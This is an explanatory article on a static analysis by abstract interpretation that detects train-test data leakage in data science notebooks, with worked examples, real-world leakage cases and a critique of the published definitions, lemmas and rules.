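# Caterina Urban's static analysis of data leakage in data science notebooks

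## What data leakage is and why it invalidates a reported accuracy

Data leakage occurs when the data meant for testing a machine learning model influences its training, so that the accuracy measured on the test data comes out too high. The mistake is often in a few ordinary lines of data preparation, and the program runs without an error message. *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning* (Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković, 2025) presents an analysis that checks such code for leakage before anyone trains the model.

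### Why developers test on unseen data

A model of this kind is a function fitted to examples. Each example is a row of a table, with columns called features that describe a case and a column called the label that holds the answer the model should predict. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels in the training data. A flexible model also fits accidents of those particular rows, which is known as overfitting, so a good fit to the training data is little evidence that the model will predict well on new cases. Developers therefore hold back some rows as test data and count how often the finished model predicts their labels correctly.

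Suppose a model would correctly predict a share p of the cases it is used on, and the m test rows are drawn at random from those cases. If nothing about the test rows influenced the model, each row is an independent trial with probability p of success. The measured accuracy then has expected value p and a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/m), which is about 0.07 for 50 rows and p = 0.5.

This reasoning depends on the test rows having no influence on the model, and leakage breaks that condition. The model's chance of success on those rows can then exceed p, and the formula for the random error does not account for the excess. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) applies the same condition to developers' decisions. If a developer changes the model after looking at results on the test data, that data has influenced the training too. Such decisions should be based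 on separate validation data, with the test data kept for a single final measurement.

### Two examples

In an example from Yang and colleagues, the code generates 200 rows of 10,000 random numbers each and gives every row one of two labels at random. There is nothing to learn, so no model's expected accuracy on new rows is more than about 0.5. The code then keeps the 25 columns that best match the labels, splits the rows into training and test data, trains a classifier and reports an accuracy of 0.76.

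The inflated accuracy comes from how the code chooses columns. A column of random numbers has no true correlation with the labels, but over 200 rows the measured correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.07 around zero, and the strongest 25 of 10,000 reach roughly 0.2 or more in either direction. Because the code computes them over all 200 rows, the chosen columns also correlate with the labels in the test rows. The classifier therefore learns an accidental pattern from the training rows that also holds in the test rows but would not hold on new data. If the code had split the rows first and chosen the columns using only the training rows, the expected accuracy would have been 0.5. Chance variation in the test score is unlikely to explain the gap, because the default split leaves 50 test rows and 0.76 is more than three standard errors above 0.5.

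*Static Analysis for Data Science*, a set of lecture slides by Urban (2024), gives a second example that is closer to everyday practice. A short program reads a table, rescales its columns, splits the rows into training and test sets, trains a model and tests it. The rescaling is min-max normalization, which replaces each value x by (x − min)/(max − min), so that every column runs from 0 to 1. If the largest value of a column is in a test row, every rescaled training value in that column depends on that row. The program reports an accuracy of 0.67, which falls to 0.33 when the rows are split before the rescaling.

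These two figures, from the team's 2022 preprint, are an illustration rather than experimental results. The input file has a placeholder name, and the team doesn't report its size or any repeated runs. A test set of three rows could produce two thirds and one third, in which case a single prediction would account for the whole difference. The 2025 article keeps a nearly identical program but omits the figures.

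Such rescaling often does very little harm, according to Yang and colleagues, because training and test data tend to have similar distributions, and leakage through preprocessing then has only a marginal influence on the model. The minimum and maximum of a large table hardly change when a quarter of its rows are removed. Choosing 25 columns out of 10,000 by their match with the labels does much more harm, because when there are few rows, many columns can match by chance. The presence of leakage therefore means that a reported accuracy is no longer justified, but it does not show how far off the number is.

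### Kinds of leakage

Test data can reach the training by several routes, and writers on the subject also count some neighbouring errors as leakage.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Taint leakage | An operation mixes information from all rows before the split | Rescaling by the largest value in the whole table |
| Overlap leakage | The same rows serve for training and testing | Copying rows of a rare class before the split, so that copies land on both sides |
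| Repeated-test leakage | Developers choose between models by their results on the same test data | Trying ten models and reporting the best test score |
| Target leakage | A feature gives away the label in a way that would not help in real use | Predicting an illness from the order for its treatment |
| Group leakage | Rows that belong together fall on both sides of the split | Putting one sibling in the training data and another in the test data |

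Urban and colleagues address taint and overlap leakage, which they group as contamination between training and test data. Besides rescaling, their examples include adding a column that marks every row whose "Amount" exceeds the average. If the code computes the average from the whole table, the new column carries information from the test rows into the training rows. They leave target and group leakage to future work, which would have to add an analysis of correlations in the data. Their tool does not target repeated-test leakage, which Yang and colleagues' rival tool does.

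Only some kinds of leakage are visible in code. A program shows whether data is rescaled before it is split into training and test sets, but it usually doesn't show that two rows describe siblings or that a column records a decision made after the diagnosis.

### What leakage has done in practice

The broadest evidence of leakage comes from science. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in published research and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown by its May 2024 update to 41 reviews from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of those papers. The list covers only errors that somebody looked for, so it gives no rate for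 science as a whole. It also defines leakage broadly enough to include test data drawn from the wrong population.

Kapoor and Narayanan's own case study shows how much such an error can affect results. Four prominent papers had reported that complex models predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one of them, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which is taint leakage. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in all four papers, the advantage of the complex models largely disappeared. Yang and colleagues' reassurance about preprocessing therefore does not always hold.

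Urban and colleagues also write that leakage "crippled the performance of real-world risk prediction systems", citing two deployed systems, one in child welfare and one in hospitals, but the original studies support a weaker claim.

The child-welfare system is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania introduced in August 2016. It scores each call to the child protection hotline from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will be removed from home within two years. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) describes the method. The developers started with more than 800 variables, chose the predictors using the full sample of 76,964 records, and only then set aside a random 30 percent for validation. They reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.77. The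 AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen child who was later removed has a higher score than one who was not, and guessing gives 0.5. The developers believed that the separate validation sample protected them from overfitting.

In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making* (2018), Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, a team that included some of the original developers, reported two mistakes. The random split had put children from the same call, such as siblings, on both sides, and the choice of predictors had used the test rows. After correcting both, they measured an AUC of 0.74 for a copy of the model. The drop was only 0.02 to 0.03, and part of it may come from the different test sample. Chouldechova and colleagues say that finding the mistakes earlier would not have changed how or whether the county deployed the tool. They attribute the inflated estimate mainly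 to the split siblings, which is group leakage, a problem the analysis by Urban's team does not address.

The hospital case is harder to call leakage between training and test data. The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the medical records company Epic, warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, their figure was lower because they excluded predictions made after a clinician had intervened.

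Kapoor and Narayanan, in the blog post *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, which Urban shows in the lecture, call the flaw in Epic's sepsis model data leakage. The model's inputs included whether a patient had received antibiotics, and by then somebody already suspected sepsis. That would be target leakage. In Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Singh, one of the researchers behind the hospital study, complains instead that Epic built the model to predict sepsis at the moment when clinicians recognized it. The University of Michigan page carrying the same statement adds the remark that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and explains that the two sides define the onset of sepsis differently. A later study, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024),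 found that the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began, which fits Singh's account. None of these sources reports that test rows had entered the training data.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that it had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 at four health systems but still produced many false alarms.

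### Looking for leakage before training

Most methods against leakage start from a suspicious result, such as an accuracy that seems too good, and search the data for hidden dependencies. Urban and colleagues object that a wrong result that looks reasonable gives nobody a reason to search. An accuracy of 0.99 might prompt questions, but 0.67 looks plausible for a decent model on a difficult problem, so the error can survive until the model is in use. The code is a more promising place to look for errors than the published paper. Kapoor and Narayanan note that none of the civil-war errors could have been caught by reading the papers.

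Much of that code sits in notebooks, documents such as Jupyter notebooks that divide a program into cells. A user can run the cells one at a time and in any order, and each cell's results stay in memory for the cells run after it. Microsoft's *NBLyzer* page describes the resulting unexpected behaviour as a major pitfall for data scientists. It matters for leakage because a user may run the cells for splitting and rescaling in the wrong order even if the document lists them correctly.

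Static analysis examines a program's code without running it, so it needs neither a trained model nor a suspicious accuracy. No method can answer every question about every program's behaviour exactly, so a static analysis has to approximate. Abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, is a way to derive approximations that err only in a chosen direction. The analysis works through the program using descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. A simple version might keep only the sign of each number. A positive number times a negative one is negative, but their sum could have any sign, so the analysis has to record it as "unknown". For leakage, a useful description of a table would include which rows of which file it came from and whether some operation has mixed those rows.

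Here, an analysis is sound if it never declares a program with leakage to be leak-free. A sound analysis can raise false alarms because it has to treat "unknown" as a possible leak. In *Statically Detecting Data Leakages in Data Science Code*, Subotić, Bojanić and Stojić (2022) also accept false positives, in exchange for an approximation that guarantees the analysis terminates. Urban and colleagues proved their analysis sound for a small model language much simpler than Python.

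### How the work came about

One of the two lines of research behind the project began at Microsoft in 2021, when Subotić and colleagues built NBLyzer, an open-source analyser for notebooks. In June 2022 Subotić, Bojanić and Stojić, all at Microsoft in Serbia, added a first leakage analysis and ran it on 2,211 notebooks from data science competitions. They believed it was the first static detection of leakage in data science code. Urban did not co-author their paper. The later team called this first analysis ad hoc and said that their formal approach had helped them find and overcome its shortcomings.

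Urban came to data leakage from the broader subject of errors in data preparation. The lecture slides divide machine learning into data preparation, model training and deployment, and describe the first stage as fragile and prone to "insidious silent bugs". Two of Urban's examples come from outside machine learning. One is an influential 2010 economics paper on public debt by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, whose analysis left out some of the data. The other is the loss of nearly 16,000 Covid-19 cases from England's official figures in 2020, reportedly because a file had more rows than a spreadsheet could hold.

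In both cases, data that should have affected the result did not. In 2018, Urban and Peter Müller published a static analysis for finding this type of error in programs. One example in the slides is a program that decides whether a pupil passes. One typing error makes it change the variable for the English mark instead of the result, and another makes it check the mathematics mark twice and skip the science mark. The program still runs and prints an answer, but the English and science marks have no effect on it. The leakage analysis applies the same idea in reverse, checking whether training and testing both use a piece of data that only one of them should use.

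Urban, Drobnjaković and Subotić published the formal version as a preprint in 2022 and as a conference paper in 2024, with Drobnjaković as first author. Their 2025 article in *Science of Computer Programming* adds complete proofs, implementation details, the full evaluation and a clearer account of which forms of leakage they address.

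## When training and test data count as independent

Proving the analysis sound requires an exact definition of the error it should rule out. Urban and colleagues define that error as a violation of a property called independence. A program has this property if no input row can affect both the training data and the test data. More precisely, in every execution, replacing any one row with any other content must leave either all the training data or all the test data unchanged.

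Training data and test data here mean the data frames that the program passes to its training and testing functions, once all rescaling and other preparation is done. A data frame is a table with named columns and numbered rows, and is the main data structure of the Python library pandas. The definition does not cover the model or its accuracy score, which always depend on the training rows.

### The definition in symbols

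Let T be the set of all possible executions of a program, and I the set of data frames that it reads from files. In an execution σ, row r of the input data frame i has the content σ(i)[r]. Train and Test are the sets of data frames that the program uses for training and for testing, and σ(U) is the content of a set U of data frames. The program is independent if

∀σ ∈ T, ∀i ∈ I, ∀r: unchanged(σ, i, r, Test) ∨ unchanged(σ, i, r, Train)

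where unchanged(σ, i, r, U) means

∀v ≠ σ(i)[r], ∃σ′ ∈ T: σ′(i)[r] = v ∧ η(σ′) = η(σ) ∧ σ′(U) = σ(U)

and η(σ) stands for the whole input except row r of i. The last formula says that whatever new content v somebody puts in row r, the program can still produce the same data in U from an otherwise identical input.

The definition replaces whole rows because programs split data into training and test sets by rows. The new content v covers every column of the row, including the label.

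The words "can still produce" allow for randomness. A program that shuffles its rows before splitting them may give different training data each time it runs, even on the same file, so comparing two runs directly could show changes unrelated to the replaced row. The definition therefore requires only that a result that was possible before the replacement is still possible after it. Suppose a shuffle puts row 1 in the training data. After row 1 is replaced, the same shuffle is still possible and gives the same test data as before. A program without random choices has only one execution for each input, so the condition is simply that any two executions whose inputs differ only in row r must agree on U.

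### An example with four rows

The 2025 article illustrates the definition with a data frame of one column and four rows, in which every value is 3 or 9. Program P rescales the whole column to run from 0 to 1, then uses the first two rows for training and the last two for testing. Program Q splits the rows first, then rescales each half by its own minimum and maximum. If all the values being rescaled are equal, the formula would divide zero by zero, so the example sets the result to 0.

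| Program | Input | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (rescale, then split) | 3, 9, 9, 9 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| P (rescale, then split) | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Q (split, then rescale) | 3, 9, 9, 9 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Q (split, then rescale) | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In P, changing the first row from 3 to 9 alters both the training half and the test half, so the two are not independent. In Q, the same change alters only the training half. The article lists the results for all 16 possible inputs, and in Q no change to a single row alters both halves.

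Every violation in P involves the input 9, 9, 9, 9. For the other 15 inputs, the rescaling turns each 3 into 0 and each 9 into 1, so a row's result depends only on that row. A developer who changed one row at a time would find nothing wrong on 11 of the 16 inputs. P still fails because the definition covers every execution, including rare ones.

### Non-interference and unused input

Independence is related to non-interference, a property from computer security. A program has non-interference if changing its private inputs never changes its public outputs. Cousot (2019) points out in *Abstract Semantic Dependency* that any such notion of dependency involves comparing at least two executions, an original and a modified one. The values from a single run of a notebook therefore can't show whether a test row influenced the training data.

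Comparing executions also shows whether one variable influences another when this is easy to misjudge from the code. In one of Cousot's examples, a program sets y to 1 and then, only if x is 0, sets y to x. The final value of y is 0 if x is 0 and 1 otherwise, so x influences y even in runs that skip the second assignment. In another, a program sets y to x and then subtracts x from y. Both lines mention x, but y always ends up as 0, so it does not depend on x.

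For data leakage, the private input is the replaced row. Ordinary non-interference fixes in advance which output is public. Urban and colleagues weaken it by letting the replaced row determine whether the public output is the training data or the test data. In Q, the test data must not depend on rows 1 and 2, and the training data must not depend on rows 3 and 4.

This notion of independence comes more directly from Urban's earlier work with Müller on unused input. *An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage* defines an input variable as unused if every outcome the program can produce is possible from every value of that variable. Its faulty program for school marks uses the mathematics mark but not the science mark, because a pupil can pass or fail with any science mark but can fail only with a failing mathematics mark. In these terms, independence means that training and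 testing do not use the same rows.

If all inputs are private, all outputs are public and the program always terminates, having no used inputs is the same as possibilistic non-interference, the version of non-interference that considers which outputs are possible. This requirement is usually too strict, since a useful program has to use some of its input. Urban and Müller note that unused input variables could be found by running a non-interference analysis once for each variable, but that this becomes cumbersome with large amounts of data. To detect leakage, the analysis would have to be repeated for different portions of each data frame.

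### From executions to sets of rows

Nobody can run a program on every possible input to check the definition, so Urban and colleagues reduce it to a question about which input rows each data frame depends on. They write i[r] ⇝ o[s] if row s of a data frame o, used for training or testing, depends on row r of the input i. This holds if, for some execution σ, we can replace row r and leave the rest of the input unchanged so that row s can no longer have the value it has in σ.

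In Q, both training rows depend on input rows 1 and 2, and both test rows depend on input rows 3 and 4. In P, every training row and every test row depends on all four input rows. The next step collects these dependencies in a map from each row of each data frame to the set of input rows it depends on. The union of these sets over all rows of a data frame is the set of input rows that the whole data frame depends on.

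Under Lemma 1 of the article, a program is free of leakage exactly when the set for each training data frame shares no rows with the set for each test data frame. Q is free of leakage because {1, 2} and {3, 4} have no row in common, but P is not, because both of its sets are {1, 2, 3, 4}.

The map identifies input rows by the variable that holds them. If a program read the same file into two variables and used one for training and the other for testing, the sets would look disjoint. The article at first assumes that programs read each file only once, then shows how to drop the assumption by replacing variable names with file names.

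Theorems 1 and 2 are meant to show that the two steps lose no information relevant to leakage, but their condition is too weak. Under Theorem 1, a program is leak-free exactly when its dependencies include every dependency shared by all leak-free programs. No such dependency exists, since a program that trains and tests on constants is leak-free and depends on no input rows. Every program therefore meets the condition, including P. Theorem 2 restates the condition for the map and has the same problem.

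The half of Lemma 1 that a sound analysis needs does not rely on these theorems, and it has a short direct proof for programs without random choices. If a program is not independent, then in some execution there is a row r such that one replacement for r changes the training data and the same or another replacement changes the test data. Some training row and some test row then depend on r, so r is in both sets. Therefore, if the sets are disjoint, the program is independent.

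The other half of the lemma fails for random splits. The definition applies to each execution separately, while the map pools dependencies from all of them. With a random shuffle, every row is in the training data in some executions and in the test data in others, so the pooled training and test sets both contain every row. The lemma would therefore imply leakage in a program that satisfies the definition. This matters because the standard splitting function of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, shuffles rows by default. Urban and colleagues say that shuffling is not an issue for their analysis, which tracks row numbers and ignores the values in the rows. In their model language, each split is also a fixed range of row numbers, which in effect removes the mismatch by considering one shuffle at a time.

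### Good practice that violates the definition

Applied as written, the definition rejects some programs whose reported accuracy is valid. The article does not discuss these cases.

The most important case is the standard way of rescaling data. Developers compute the minimum and maximum from the training rows and use these to rescale the test rows too, just as they would later rescale new cases. For the input 3, 9, 9, 9, this gives training data of 0, 1 and test data of 1, 1. If the first row changes to 9, all four results become 0, under the same convention for equal values. Changing one input row has changed both the training and the test data, so the program violates independence.

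The test rows had no influence on the training, however, or on the rescaling, which is in effect the first step of the model. Program Q, the article's example of a leak-free program, is the worse practice of the two. For the input 3, 9, 9, 9, it turns a 9 into 1 in the training half and into 0 in the test half, so the model is tested on numbers that don't mean what they meant in training.

Yang and colleagues require training to be independent of the data used for evaluation, but not the reverse. Influence in the other direction is harmless, as in the corrected version of one of their examples, which selects features using only the training rows. P would still violate this one-way requirement, because changing the last row of 9, 9, 9, 3 to 9 changes the training data from 1, 1 to 0, 0. The symmetric definition is convenient because it can be applied without identifying which input rows are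 the test rows. In P, that is not obvious from the dependencies, since the test data depend on all four rows.

Removing rows before the split can also violate independence. Suppose a program drops incomplete rows, then uses the first two remaining rows for training and the rest for testing. With four complete rows, rows 1 and 2 go to training and rows 3 and 4 to testing. If somebody deletes a value from row 1, the program drops it and row 3 moves into training. This one change alters both sets, even though they share no rows and no training value depends on a test value.

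Yang and colleagues acknowledge that filters that remove rows could technically leak information in the sense of non-interference. They deliberately ignore these filters because data scientists often remove rows, and warnings about it would not be very useful. That seems reasonable for dropping incomplete rows, which only affects which rows end up in the training set and which in the test set. A filter that removes outliers by comparing each row with the average of the whole table is more suspect, because the test rows then help decide which training rows remain.

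Splitting by date raises the same difficulty. A developer may train a model on older records and test it on newer ones to imitate how it will be used. The definition allows a replacement to change any column, including the date, so a single replacement can move a row between the training and test sets, changing both.

### Inflated accuracy that satisfies the definition

Independence also does not guarantee a valid accuracy. Suppose a developer trains ten models on the same training rows, tests them all on the same 50 test rows and reports the best score. The training and test data are independent, since no row affects both. But if each model has a true accuracy of 0.5 and their errors are unrelated, the best of the ten scores will be about 0.61 on average. The developer used the test data to choose a model, but the definition covers only the data frames that go into training and testing.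 Yang and colleagues' requirement rules this out because it also covers developers' decisions.

The definition also does not cover similarities already in the file. If rows 1 and 3 contain the same record, replacing row 1 leaves row 3 unchanged, so a program can train on one and test on the other, and its training and test data still count as independent. If the program itself copies a record before the split, replacing the original also changes the copy, so training on one and testing on the other counts as a leak. Independence is therefore a property of the program and does not mean that the rows are statistically independent. For the same reason, the definition misses siblings on opposite sides of the split and columns that reveal the label.

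The definition has a less obvious gap in how it handles randomness. Before splitting the data, a program might fill in missing values with random draws from a normal distribution, using the mean and standard deviation of the whole table. Replacing a test row would then change the probability of each filled-in training value but would not make any value impossible, because a normal distribution can produce any number. The program therefore satisfies the definition, even though its training data contain information about the test rows.

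### A yes-or-no property

A leak violates independence whether its effect is large or small. The selection of random columns that produced an accuracy of 0.76 violates it, and so does a rescaling that hardly changes the data.

Urban and colleagues suggest a quantitative extension for finding target leakage, though they do not propose a way to estimate the inflation. The extension would generalize a framework by Mazzucato, Campion and Urban (2024) that distinguishes input variables by the size of their impact on a program's outcome, where earlier formal methods checked only whether a program used a variable. It would look for input data with an unusually large impact on a trained model's predictions. A column recording that a patient had already received antibiotics might stand out in this way, but so might a legitimate symptom that predicts the illness well. Somebody who knows how the hospital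 collected the data would still have to tell the two apart.

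## How the analysis tracks rows, columns and taint through a notebook

An analyser cannot build the full map of row dependencies from code alone, because the number of rows depends on the data file. The map would also be large, since rescaling a table of 1,000 rows makes each row depend on all 1,000, which gives a million dependencies. Urban and colleagues' analysis therefore keeps one short record for each data frame.

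### What the analysis records

The record for a data frame has a set of entries and a flag. Each entry names a source file, a set of columns and an interval of row numbers. For example, the entry "credit.csv, {Age, Amount}, [0, 25]" means that the data frame may depend on rows 0 to 25 of those two columns. Row numbers start at 0, as in Python.

An entry may include more than the data frame depends on, but it should never leave anything out. If a program selects only rows 3 and 90, the interval is [3, 90]. If the columns are unknown, the entry allows any column. Sets of several intervals would be more precise but slower, and Urban and colleagues found no need for them in their notebooks.

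The flag marks possible taint, meaning that every row of the data frame may depend on all the rows in its entries, as happens after rescaling.

### How each statement changes the record

The small model language has five kinds of statement.

| Statement | Python counterparts | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Read | `read_csv`, `read_excel` | Creates an entry for the file with any columns and rows [0, ∞], without taint |
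| Select | `iloc`, `loc` | Narrows the columns and rows to the selected ones, unless the data frame is tainted |
| Merge | `concat`, `merge`, arithmetic and comparisons | Combines the entries of both data frames, with taint if either has it |
| Function | `mean`, `fit_transform` and others | Keeps the entries; aggregation and normalization add taint |
| Use | `fit`, `predict` | Changes nothing, but marks the data frame as training or test data |

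When a program selects rows, the analysis converts their positions in the current table to row numbers in the original file. If a table holds rows 10 to 15 of a file, selecting positions 1 and 2 gives rows 11 and 12. If the table is tainted, the analysis leaves its entries unchanged. After rescaling, even a single selected row may depend on the minimum and maximum of the whole table, so narrowing its interval would hide that dependency.

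When a merge combines two entries from the same file that share a column and a row, the analysis replaces them with one larger entry. For example, the row intervals [1, 10] and [9, 12] become [1, 12]. Entries from different files stay separate.

### The soundness theorem and the final check

Once the analysis has gone through the program, it compares the records of the training and test data. Let γ(x) be the set of all file rows in the entries of a data frame x. Lemma 2 of the article states that a program is independent if

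γ(o₁) ∩ γ(o₂) = ∅ for every o₁ ∈ Train and o₂ ∈ Test.

The reverse does not hold, since the intervals may include rows that have no influence.

The lemma relies on the records being sound, meaning that each one contains every input row its data frame depends on. If they are, disjoint records mean disjoint dependencies, and the program is independent by the half of Lemma 1 that has a direct proof. Theorem 3 is supposed to establish soundness, but it has the same flaw as Theorems 1 and 2 and, as stated, would imply that every program is leak-free. Its one-sentence proof contains the useful claim that every rule in the table above includes all the dependencies it should.

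### A notebook that scales before it splits

The article's main example is a notebook with six cells. Cell 1 imports libraries, and cell 2 reads credit.csv and selects the features X (age and amount) and the label y (whether the bank approved the credit). Cell 3 rescales X, cell 4 splits X and y, cell 5 trains a model and cell 6 tests it. The test set is 2.5 percent of the data, which the article models as the first rows of the table. Suppose the file has 1,000 rows. The rules then give these records:

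| Data frame | Columns | Rows | Tainted |
|---|---|---|---|
| `data`, after reading | Any | [0, ∞] | No |
| `X`, before rescaling | Age, Amount | [0, ∞] | No |
| `X`, after rescaling | Age, Amount | [0, ∞] | Yes |
| `X_train` | Age, Amount | [0, ∞] | Yes |
| `X_test` | Age, Amount | [0, ∞] | Yes |
| `y_train` | Approved | [26, 999] | No |
| `y_test` | Approved | [0, 25] | No |

The labels have separate rows because the program never rescaled them. The features share all their rows because selecting from tainted data does not narrow the interval, so the check reports a leak.

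Taint also carries over from one step to the next. In the program that marks every row whose amount exceeds the average, computing the average creates a tainted data frame. Comparing the "Amount" column with it is a merge, so the new column is tainted too, while the "Age" column remains untainted.

### A notebook that uses one row twice

A notebook from the team's evaluation reads heart.csv and splits it by hand at a row number called `split`. It takes `X.iloc[:split+1]` for training and `X.iloc[split:end]` for testing. Pandas leaves out the end point of such a range, but the developer apparently thought they needed to add 1.

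Suppose the table has 300 rows and `split` is 240. The training data has the interval [0, 240] and the test data has [240, 299]. Row 240 is in both, so the check reports overlap leakage. No operation mixed the rows, so an analysis that tracked only taint would miss the overlap. The effect is small here, since one of 60 test rows can change the measured accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points.

The rules take such row numbers as given. The article does not explain how the tool compares `split` with `split+1` when it can't work out their values in advance.

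### Two conflicting treatments of taint

The worked example in the article's May 2025 preprint does not follow the preprint's own rule for selection. It narrows the tainted features to intervals that do not overlap (with 1,000 rows, these would be [26, 999] for training and [0, 25] for testing), so comparing rows would find no leak. The example still reports one because it uses another version of the final check, which the preprint describes as equivalent to the condition in Lemma 2. This version requires that no training entry overlaps a test entry and that, if the two come from the same file, neither data frame is tainted.

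The two versions give different results for a program that splits the table first and then rescales each half separately, which the article counts as leak-free. The training data has rows [26, 999], the test data has rows [0, 25], and both are tainted. Comparing rows correctly finds no leak, but the version with the taint condition rejects the program because both halves come from credit.csv.

| Selecting from tainted data | Final check | Scale, then split | Split, then scale each half |
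|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all rows | Rows only | Leak found | Accepted |
| Keeps all rows | Rows and taint | Leak found | False alarm |
| Narrows the rows | Rows only | Leak missed | Accepted |
| Narrows the rows | Rows and taint | Leak found | False alarm |

Only the printed selection rule with the plain comparison of rows gives the right answer for both programs. With that rule, the taint condition is unnecessary and causes false alarms. Narrowing the rows without the taint condition is worse, because it misses the leak.

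The check with the taint condition is also too lenient, because it counts two entries as overlapping only if they share a column, whereas independence concerns whole rows. A program that trained on the "Age" column and tested on the "Amount" column of the same rows would pass, even though replacing any row could change both the training and the test data. This probably matters little in practice, since a model normally needs the same columns for training and testing.

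The conflict is older than the 2025 preprint. *Abstract Interpretation-Based Data Leakage Static Analysis* (Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban, 2022) and the conference version, *An Abstract Interpretation-Based Data Leakage Static Analysis* (Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban, 2024), both include the same selection rule and an example that conflicts with it. They also present the two versions of the check as equivalent. The evaluation gives little evidence of which version the tool uses, though neither of the two notebooks with false alarms involved scaling after a split.

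The choice makes no difference when a program follows the standard practice of rescaling the test rows with the minimum and maximum of the training rows. If the program computes these values by aggregation and applies them by arithmetic, the merge rule adds the training rows to the record of the test data. Both versions then report a leak, as the symmetric definition of independence requires, although the practice is harmless.

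### A leak that the printed rules miss

The rules for merging and selecting cause a more serious problem when a program does both. Suppose a table has 100 rows and the first ten belong to a rare class. A developer appends copies of those ten rows, then uses the first 80 rows of the enlarged table for training and the other 30 for testing. The last ten test rows are copies of training rows, which is a standard case of overlap leakage.

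The analysis combines the original entry [0, ∞] with the copied entry [0, 9] into [0, ∞]. Selecting the first 80 positions gives [0, 79], and the rest gives [80, 109]. These intervals do not overlap and nothing is tainted, so either version of the check accepts the program, even though the record of the test data should have included rows 0 to 9.

The selection rule wrongly treats position 100 in the enlarged table as row 100 of the file. The same error can arise after joining two tables on a shared column, since the join drops rows without a match and moves up the rows below them. Even without a merge, if a program keeps every second row and then takes the last half of the result, the recorded interval covers the wrong part of the file.

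All these programs can be written in the model language, so they contradict the claim in the proof of Theorem 3, and the example with copied rows contradicts Lemma 2. To fix this, the rule could narrow the interval only when the table is known to be an unbroken run of file rows in their original order, and otherwise keep the whole interval, as it already does for tainted data. This would restore the missing dependencies but cause more false alarms. The implementation may handle these cases differently from the printed rules.

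### Cells that run out of order

The rules above apply to a fixed sequence of statements, but a user can run a notebook's cells in many orders. NBLyzer therefore analyses one cell and passes the resulting records to every cell that could run next. Urban and colleagues intend it to work inside a code editor, where highlighting or running a cell can start the analysis. The editor could then warn the user that running that cell would lead to a leak.

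A cell can follow if it uses at least one data frame that it does not define itself, and if each such data frame already has a record with a non-empty row interval. In the credit notebook, cells 3 and 4 can both follow cell 2, because both need only data frames that cell 2 creates. Cell 5 has to wait until cell 4 has created the training data. The possible sequences include these:

| Cells run | Result |
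|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Taint leakage, because the rescaling comes before the split |
| 2, 4, 5, 6 | No leakage, because nothing is rescaled |
| 2, 4, 3, 5, 6 | No leakage, because the rescaling does not change the data already split off |

The order in which cells are run can also cause overlap leakage. Some notebooks in the evaluation use the same variable name for the whole table and for the training part that the split returns. If the user skips the cell with the split, that name still refers to the whole table, and the model trains on all its rows.

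According to Drobnjaković and colleagues, the search stops when it reaches a maximum number of cells K, no further cell meets the condition, repeating a cell no longer changes the records, or it finds an error such as a leak. The default K is 5, the length of the leaking sequence above. If the notebook read the file in one cell and selected the columns in another, the leak would take six cells to appear and the default search would miss it. Users can remove the limit, but the number of sequences grows quickly when many cells can follow one another.

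The printed condition also never lets the analysis move from one cell to another that needs no existing data frame, such as a cell that reads a second file. Suppose a notebook reads the same file into two variables in separate cells, then trains on one and tests on the other. A search that starts without any records would never have both variables available, so it would miss the leak.

### Which functions cause taint

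The analysis doesn't examine the code of library functions. It looks up their names in a hand-made list that covers the most common functions of pandas and scikit-learn. Urban and colleagues took this list unchanged from the earlier version of NBLyzer. Three groups of functions cause taint:

- aggregation, such as `sum`, `mean`, `max` and `groupby`
- normalization and scaling, such as `fit_transform`
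- filling in missing values, such as `fillna` and `interpolate`

A list of function names is simple to extend, but it doesn't capture how a program uses each function. For example, `fillna` taints the table even when it fills every gap with 0, which mixes no information between rows. Omitting a function that does mix rows is more serious for soundness. The model language treats any function outside the tainting groups as keeping each row's dependencies unchanged, so the analysis can miss a leak.

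NBLyzer handles user-defined functions by inserting their code wherever the notebook calls them. This works only if an earlier cell in the sequence defines the function. Otherwise, NBLyzer treats the function as undefined and coarsely approximates its behaviour.

### Where the proof stops

The model language has no branches, loops or function calls. NBLyzer handles all three, but the published proof does not cover them. A loop could make a row interval grow forever, which abstract interpretation normally prevents by replacing the growing bound with infinity. Urban and colleagues never needed to do this in their evaluation, because loops over the rows of a data frame are uncommon.

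The tool supports only part of Python 3, and Urban and colleagues name two omissions that make it unsound. One is aliasing, in which two variables refer to the same data frame. After the assignment `b = a`, a command that rescales `a` in place also changes `b`, but an analysis without aliasing would still record `b` as untainted. The other is dynamic code evaluation, in which a program builds code as text and then runs it. The text may not exist until the program runs, so the tool may not be able to analyse it beforehand.

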